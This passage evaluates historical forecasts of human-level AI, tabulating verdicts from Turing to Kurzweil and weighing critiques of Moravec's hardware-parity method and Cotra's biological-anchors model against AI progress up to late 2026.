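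ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, is closer to a measure of general learning. It puts a system into small game-like environments without instructions, and the system must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the environments. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. It scored 99.9% on a second harness with features OpenAI designed to manage the model's memory of earlier steps. The foundation uses the 62.7% score for comparisons with other models.

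OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" the test, while the foundation said it was not claiming the model is artificial general intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that it is, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026). A single test cannot settle whether a model is artificial general intelligence. Sarma and colleagues warn that leading AI tests are often saturated within two years, and that test questions can leak into a model's training data.

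Part of the dispute is about the definition. Sarma and colleagues require a system to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, requires performance at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and calls it plausible that developers will reach this level by 2030. Muehlhauser's test includes jobs such as plumbing and nursing, so it also requires capable robots.

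The best evidence on ordinary intellectual work comes from people who use the systems for it. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the system completed successfully had needed human intervention. An adult professional can usually finish a day's work alone, though a human intern needs help too.

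On this evidence, AI in late 2026 exceeds most people at many intellectual tasks but does not clearly meet the definition of human-level AI. Whether it does is disputed, but the verdicts on forecast dates up to 2023 are the same either way. The 1994 estimate, for example, was 11 years too early if GPT-6 Astra counts as human-level, and at least 11 years too early if it does not. The dispute matters more for forecasts that are still open. Arrival in 2026 would fall within Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030, and would miss Moravec's date of about 2028 by less than a quarter of his forecast's length.

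### The verdicts

The table scores each forecast as worded, with the usual margin of a quarter of the forecast's length for "about". Good's 1959 range applied only if someone built the machine by 2059. The forecast can no longer be right, but it will count as wrong only if the machine arrives by then. His 1965 forecast was a probability, so "missed" means only that the event he thought likely did not happen.

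| Forecaster | Made | Event | Date named | State of affairs on that date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | 1950 | A program misleads interrogators at least 30% of the time | About 2000 | Judges easily recognised chatbots | Missed |
| Turing | 1950 | People speak of machines thinking without expecting contradiction | 2000 | Usage varied, with no agreed way to measure it | Too vague |
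| Simon | 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | The best program played amateur chess | Missed |
| Simon | 1957 | A computer discovers and proves an important theorem | 1967 | None had | Missed |
| Simon | 1957 | A computer writes music of considerable aesthetic value | 1967 | Computers had composed music, but critics had no common standard | Too vague |
| Good | 1959 | A really useful artificial brain, if built by 2059 | 1972 to 1989 | None existed | Missed, if the condition holds |
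| Simon | 1960 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1980 | Expert systems did narrow tasks | Missed |
| Good | 1962 | Machines bring about explosive scientific progress | 1978 | None did | Missed |
| Shannon | 1963 | Machines smarter than people | "A long way in the future" | No date to check | Too vague |
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probable than not | By 2000 | None existed | Missed |
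| Minsky | 1967 | The problem of AI "substantially solved" | 1987 to 1997 | Computers excelled at chess but not at most intellectual work | Missed |
| Good | 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | None existed | Missed |
| Moravec | 1978 | 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second for about $1 million | 1988 | Supercomputers costing $20 million were hundreds of times too slow | Missed |
| Solomonoff | 1985 | Human-level problem solving in specific fields | 2001 to 2055 | Range still open in 2026 | Not yet due |
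| Moravec | 1988 | 10<sup>13</sup> for $10 million | Before 2010 | Virginia Tech had it for $5.2 million in 2003 | Met |
| Moravec | 1988 | 10<sup>13</sup> for $1,000 | By 2030 | A $499 console had it in 2020 | Met |
| Moravec | 1988 | Human-like performance | About 2028 | Disputed in 2026 | Not yet due |
| Waltz | 1988 | Memory for a brain at $20 million | 2017 | It cost about $300 million | Missed |
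| Kurzweil | 1992 | A personal computer as fast as the brain | 2012 | Only the largest supercomputers came close | Missed |
| Kurzweil | 1992 | The same for memory | 2019 | Enough working memory cost about $400,000 | Missed |
| Vinge | 1993 | Intelligence greater than human | By 2023 | GPT-4 could not finish most long tasks | Missed |
| Vinge | 1993 | The same | 2005 to 2030 | Range still open in 2026 | Not yet due |
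| Unidentified | 1994 | Human-level AI | 2015 | Separate systems for games, images and speech | Missed |
| Cochrane and Pearson | 1995 | Computers faster than 10<sup>13</sup> | 2004 | The Earth Simulator had passed this in 2002 | Met |
| Cochrane and Pearson | 1995 | Home systems that understand ordinary language | 2005 | None did so reliably | Missed |
| Cochrane | 1995 | A supercomputer stores as much as a person | By 2015 | Sequoia had about ten bytes per synapse | Met, on most estimates |
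| Moravec | 1998 | 10<sup>14</sup> in a supercomputer | About 2008 | Blue Gene/L had passed this in 2005 | Met |
| Moravec | 1998 | 10<sup>14</sup> for $1,000 | 2020s | A $699 graphics card reached it in 2020 | Met, at low precision |
| Moravec | 1998 | Human-like performance for $1,000 | About 2038 | Date lies ahead | Not yet due |
| Bostrom | 1998 | 10<sup>14</sup> in a supercomputer | 2004 to 2008 | Reached in 2005 | Met |
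| Bostrom | 1998 | 10<sup>17</sup> in a supercomputer | 2015 to 2024 | Reached in 2018 | Met |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | 10<sup>12</sup> for $1,000 | 2009 | A $299 graphics card had it in 2008 | Met |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> for $1,000 | By 2020 | Home computers were at least 170 times too slow | Missed |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | Human-level AI | By 2029 | Disputed in 2026 | Not yet due |
| Yudkowsky | 1999 | AI that improves itself far beyond people | 2020 | GPT-3 wrote fluent but unreliable text | Missed |
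| Pearson | 2002 | Computers match people in overall intelligence | By 2015 | No system was general | Missed |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | A technological singularity | About 2045 | Date lies ahead | Not yet due |

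## Whether matching the brain's hardware was the right basis for a date

Supercomputers passed Moravec's 1988 figure for the brain in 2002, and human-level AI did not follow. Anyone who dates human-level AI by hardware parity relies on three premises:

1. A number of operations per second can express how much work the brain does.
2. A computer that performs that many operations can do the same work.
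3. The software will be ready soon after the hardware.

### Brains and computers use computation differently

In his 2021 essay, a dialogue with imagined versions of Moravec and Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky argued that counting operations is a poor way to compare brains with computers. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect human-level AI in the year when engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. Yudkowsky thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing operations seems reasonable only because people know less about how the brain computes than about how it uses energy.

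Yudkowsky's examples suggest that the brain figure is too high. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain can take only about 100 steps in sequence when it recognises something at a glance. It makes up for this with billions of neurons working at once. A fast computer can do parallel work one step at a time, but slow parallel hardware can't quickly complete a long chain of steps in which each depends on the last. Some tasks may therefore take far fewer operations on a computer than in the brain. Yudkowsky adds that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than physics allows.

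That last figure measures energy, so it doesn't show that a computer could think with fewer operations. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Jacob Cannell argued that the brain is already close to the physical limits of practical computers. The point about sequential steps also matters less for neural networks, which run on chips that do thousands of operations at once.

The comparison with energy also leaves out scarcity. Engineers could supply 20 watts long before anyone built an electronic computer, so AI never lacked that much power. But computing power was scarce, as AlexNet's success with a training method from the 1980s suggests. Even a rough estimate of the computing a mind needs can therefore help predict when human-level AI will arrive. Yudkowsky's objection still limits how much it helps, because nobody knows how rough the conversion from brains to computers is. Carlsmith's range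 alone spans a factor of 10,000.

### Capacity without a design

The claim that a computer as fast as the brain can do the brain's work could mean two things. The weaker claim is that some possible program would do the work on such a computer, even if no one ever writes it. McCarthy could have agreed with that. The stronger claim, which a forecaster needs in order to arrive at a date, is that engineers who have the computer will be able to make it do the work.

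The roboticist Alan Winfield objected in 2006 that no amount of computing power would produce AI without a design for it. Yudkowsky makes a similar argument using three quantities: the computing power available, how much people know about building AI, and the computing power needed at each level of knowledge. Moravec could graph the first, but nobody could graph the other two. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a joke law that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world would end without knowing the IQ required now.

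Rodney Brooks doubted that there was a single design for intelligence. In *AI*, a column for the magazine *Manufacturing Engineering*, Brooks (1988) described intelligence as a large, complex collection of simpler processes that researchers would have to work out one by one. If so, no amount of hardware would produce them all at once, and a forecaster would have reason to expect a long wait to allow time for each. Brooks did not predict a year.

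Yudkowsky has an imagined Moravec reply that evolution produced the brain by blind trial and error, so engineers with the same computing power should not find the brain very hard to match. Yudkowsky answers that, by this reasoning, supercomputers should already have been better at matching spiders' vision and agility. By 2020 nobody had fully reproduced even a roundworm's behaviour.

Neural networks are a better reply to Brooks. Engineers have used much the same training methods to build systems that translate, write programs and describe pictures, without working out by hand how to do each task. A trained network may well contain many separate processes, as Brooks expected of a mind, but its builders did not have to discover them one at a time.

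### Whether software follows hardware

Carl Shulman, another of the researchers who replied to Yudkowsky, argued that hardware was the most important thing to forecast. The computing power used for AI has grown by many factors of ten, while the amount of human work has grown by only a few. In most attempts to separate their effects, hardware accounts for more of the progress. More computing power also helps researchers improve the software by letting them run more experiments.

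Vanessa Kosoy objected that even when the number of researchers stays the same, they keep finding new methods, so slow growth in labour doesn't mean slow progress in software. She asked whether more computing power would let old methods match new ones, for example whether alpha-beta pruning, a search method from classic chess programs, could match AlphaGo at Go, or whether chatbots with scripted replies could compete with GPT-3.

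Mark Xu answered that beyond a certain point, each method gains little from more computing power. A new method may do no better than an old one on a small computer but keep improving on a large one. If he is right, better hardware makes new methods worth finding, and researchers find them fairly soon. AlexNet fits this account, though one case can't show that researchers will always find a suitable method.

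Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, cited tests of chess programs that explain part of the disagreement. The program Fritz won the world computer chess championship in 1995. Modern software would have cut the computing cost of winning by a factor of about 50, and modern hardware would have cut it by a factor of far more than 1,000, so hardware contributed more by this measure. But Christiano added that the result reverses if the target is the standard of play in 2015, because the old programs could not reach that standard on any practical amount of hardware.

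The share of progress that comes from hardware therefore depends on whether existing software can reach the target. In 1988 nobody knew whether the software of the time could reach human-level AI. Moravec's forecast required either that it could or that researchers would find better software in time, and nobody could tell which from a graph of computer speeds.

Kosoy also pointed out that software does not always follow hardware quickly. By Yudkowsky's dating, supercomputers had passed Moravec's figure in 2008, and 13 years later there was still no human-level AI. The writer Gwern replied that Moravec had treated cheap hardware as a condition for starting the research in earnest. The length of the wait therefore depends on whether it is counted from supercomputers or from cheap machines. A $1,000 machine passed Moravec's 1988 figure between 2017 and 2020, so by late 2026 the wait was six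 to nine years by that count, and 24 years counting from the first supercomputer to pass the figure.

### Running a mind and training one

Parity forecasts compare the speed of brains and computers, which leaves out training compute. Early forecasters knew that a machine would have to learn. Waltz, for example, allowed up to twenty years for one attempt. At 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second, the speed that Cotra's 2020 study assumed for a brain-like network, twenty years of learning takes about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. But a neural network needs much more practice than a child. Yudkowsky gives Cotra's figure as about 10<sup>13</sup> training updates, each a small adjustment of the network's connections. If every update requires running the network for one second, training takes 10<sup>29</sup> operations, about 16,000 times as many as twenty years of learning. A computer just fast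 enough to run the network would need more than 300,000 years to train it.

Yudkowsky's imagined Open Philanthropy calls this gap obvious and suggests that Moravec overlooked it because he wanted an early date. Yudkowsky rejects this. When Moravec was writing, a programmer wrote a chess program, perhaps tuned a few values, and ran it. Engineers could train neural networks only about three layers deep, because in deeper ones the signals that adjust the connections faded or grew out of control. Even in 2007, the winning entry in a machine-learning contest run by Netflix averaged the predictions of 107 separate models. Its builders had no standard way to get better results by using the same computing power on one large model.

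Moravec had also allowed for more than one lifetime of learning, as Shulman noted. He expected human-level AI when brain-scale computers became cheap enough for ordinary research, and in his 1998 model each of 1,000 researchers had one. They could do a great deal of trial and error, but he did not estimate how much they would need.

### How Cotra rebuilt the method

Astral Codex Ten reports that Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher there, to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. In 2020 she posted the result as *Draft report on AI timelines*. Her target was transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and she asked when a developer could afford to train it. The calculation has five steps:

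1. Estimate the training compute that transformative AI would need with the methods of 2020.
2. Reduce this estimate for each later year, as better algorithms do the same job with fewer operations.
3. Forecast how many operations a dollar will buy.
4. Forecast how much a developer will spend on one training run.
5. For each year, work out the chance that the affordable amount exceeds the required amount.

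Step 1 still relies on biology. Cotra used several comparisons, which she called anchors. The lowest is the computation a human brain does as a person grows up. The highest is the computation done by all the nervous systems in the history of animal evolution, more than 10<sup>40</sup> operations, most of it in tiny worms called nematodes. Between them are estimates for training a neural network about as capable as the brain. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she gave the anchors a combined weight of 90% and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

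The estimates for neural networks depend on how long the network must work before its trainers can tell whether it did well. They can judge a guess at the next word in a moment, but might need a year to judge a business plan. The table extends the calculation above to longer tasks, with the same 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second and 10<sup>13</sup> updates.

| Working time per update | Training compute, operations |
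|---|---|
| One second | 10<sup>29</sup> |
| One hour | 4 × 10<sup>32</sup> |
| One year | 3 × 10<sup>36</sup> |

For comparison, OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Cotra combined the anchors with her forecasts of prices, spending and algorithms, and arrived at a median year of 2050. In 2022 she moved it to 2040.

Yudkowsky thought that Cotra had repeated Moravec's mistake with a different biological quantity. He noticed that her date of 2050 was exactly thirty years away, which fit the writer Charles Platt's old rule that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years ahead. He also questioned her assumption that better algorithms would halve the required computing power every two to three years. Applied to the past, this assumption implied that engineers with the methods of 2006 could have matched any AI system of 2021 by using about fifty times as much computing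 power. He found this absurd, because the methods of 2006 could not use that much. He expected researchers to look for methods that needed less computing power, and by 2040 to be using ones Cotra had not imagined.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the weaknesses that critics had found in the study, but still considered its method useful for the more modest purpose of setting limits on plausible dates. He made this case in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, a post on Cold Takes. In an earlier post there, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, he argued that developers would probably pass some of the more extreme anchors this century. Someone who had assumed that human-level AI was centuries away would have to explain why even that much computing would not be enough.

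This defence works only if the training methods would succeed at the larger scale. Yudkowsky doubted they would, and guessed that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Cannell thought hardware was more important than Yudkowsky allowed, but he also criticised Cotra for spreading her probability over anchors that had little basis in engineering. He expected most readers to ignore the options for changing her model and remember only its median.

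### How Cotra's inputs have held up

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares Cotra's assumptions with what happened next. It draws on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who tested Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model against data from the research organisation Epoch AI. Davidson had added the possibility that AI systems would speed up AI research, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

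The comparison uses effective compute, the number of operations in a training run multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year according to Epoch AI's data. Their forecasts of spending and prices were fairly close, but they left out the lengthening of training runs and greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. They expected algorithms to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, when the actual figure was about three times.

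Cotra had based her estimate mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of how much computing it took to match AlexNet. By 2019 this took 44 times fewer operations than in 2012, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. She lengthened this to two to three years, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow test with a clear score than on general ability. Later research found that the rate of progress differs about tenfold between tasks and is higher on hard ones, where more improvements remain to be found. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

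The table shows how much each error mattered. It assumes constant growth and that developers needed a 10<sup>12</sup>-fold increase in effective compute from 2020, roughly the gap Astral Codex Ten describes. The 2.8 in the first and third rows is the expected 3.6 divided by 1.3.

| Yearly growth in operations per training run | Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly growth in effective compute | Gap closes |
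|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold, as expected | 1.3-fold, as expected | 3.6-fold | 2042 |
| 3.6-fold, as measured | 1.3-fold, as expected | 4.7-fold | 2038 |
| 2.8-fold, as expected | 3-fold, as measured | 8.4-fold | 2033 |
| 3.6-fold, as measured | 3-fold, as measured | 10.7-fold | 2032 |

Correcting only the figure for algorithms moves the date nine years earlier. By contrast, requiring a thousand times more training compute would move it less than three years later at the measured growth rate, and a little over five years later at the expected rate. Kurzweil's 1992 date was sensitive to the growth rate in the same way. Astral Codex Ten found that the model's dates barely change even when it uses only the anchor for a brain-sized network with tasks lasting hours to days.

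Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had attributed this overconfidence partly to the model's use of single values, rather than ranges, for the rates of progress in algorithms and prices. He had also correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed.

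When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030. Astral Codex Ten takes this as a sign that the method was sound, because 2030 agrees with current expectations. Agreement with other forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks, since nobody has yet been able to check the date against the arrival of transformative AI. The growth rate may also not last, because much of it comes from developers spending more on each run and running it for longer, and neither can multiply every year for decades.

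Cotra's estimate of 2050 has not been proved wrong yet, and it could still turn out to be close if AI progress slowed sharply. In a reply to Yudkowsky's 2025 post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one commenter argued that her dates had not obviously held up worse than his. Yudkowsky's predictions are hard to judge because in the 2021 essay he declined to name a median year and wrote only that hers seemed too late.

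### What large neural networks support

The growth of neural networks supports part of the first premise. Counting the operations used to train a network has helped predict how well it will do compared with another, and Astral Codex Ten reports that this relationship has mostly held since 2020. But it doesn't show that a machine has to match the brain's operations per second, or that it will be as capable as a person once it does.

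On the strong reading, the second premise is false. By 2018, engineers had supercomputers that exceeded every common estimate of the brain's computing power, but they could not make them do what the brain does. The weak reading has not been disproved, and the success of neural networks makes it more plausible, though nobody can prove it until someone builds the program.

The third premise has fared better than McCarthy expected. In 2004 he doubted that bigger neural networks and another thousandfold increase in speed would be enough. Developers have since used far more than a thousand times as much computing, and the resulting systems do much that he thought would need new ideas, although they needed some new ideas too. Yudkowsky guessed that GPT models would level off near GPT-4. That looks wrong if it covers everything developers have built since, but the later systems did not rely on scale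 alone. In about 2024 developers began letting models use extra computing while working on an answer, and the length of tasks they could complete then grew faster. According to Astral Codex Ten, this change was too small to count as the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected.

### Right dates from wrong reasoning

In 2025 Brooks looked back at his column and found old predictions that had come true without good reasons behind them. In 1949 Edmund Berkeley had seen that the ENIAC computer could do 500 multiplications a second, and imagined machines that would work as stenographers, translators and psychiatrists. Two of the three now exist. But a ten-cent chip is about 100,000 times as fast as the computers Berkeley knew, and the machines that translate are a million times faster than that chip. Brooks judged that Berkeley was right about the direction but could not have known when, or whether, such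 machines would arrive.

Brooks also returned to a 1962 paper by Bernard Widrow of Stanford, who predicted computers that people would teach instead of program. Widrow's machine had 102 adjustable connections, a quarter of which did not work, and he planned one with 1,500. Today's language models, which write programs on request, have more than a billion times as many. Brooks admitted that he had exaggerated Widrow's claim in 1988, but he still thought the claim was unjustified for its time.

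Moravec's date for human-like performance, about 2028, may turn out to be almost right. Christiano read him as expecting transformative AI between 2010 and 2030, and thought Yudkowsky had been unfair to him. Those years are Moravec's dates for the hardware, but 2028 falls within them. Shulman wrote in 2021 that AI was years behind Moravec's forecasts but was booming at about the level of computing power Moravec had pointed to. Christiano added that anyone who calls a forecasting method worthless should say which other method did better.

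If human-level AI arrives around 2028, Moravec will have been right for partly the wrong reasons. He expected it in a personal computer and did not work out how much computation training would take. He also did not expect anyone to pay for the data centres, costing billions of dollars, in which developers now train their models. These two errors push the date in opposite directions. Suppose $1,000 buys 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second, as he forecast for 2030. Then $10 billion buys ten million times as much, which performs about 10<sup>27</sup> operations in 100 days. That is a hundredth of the 10<sup>29</sup> in the one-second row above. Better algorithms could close that gap in a little over four years at the measured rate. The match would be only partly luck, because cheap computing makes both a brain-speed home computer and a very large training run affordable. But Moravec could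 not have known in 1988 that the two errors would roughly cancel.

One correct year would also be weak evidence for the method, since Moravec's own dates ranged from 1988 to 2038. Yudkowsky likewise argues that one of Cotra's many anchors may be right by coincidence. The intermediate steps in a forecast are a stricter test. Moravec's 1991 schedule put three generations of animal-like robots before human-like reasoning, but GPT-4, which learned mostly from text, passed professional exams in 2023 without a robot body or any of those earlier stages.
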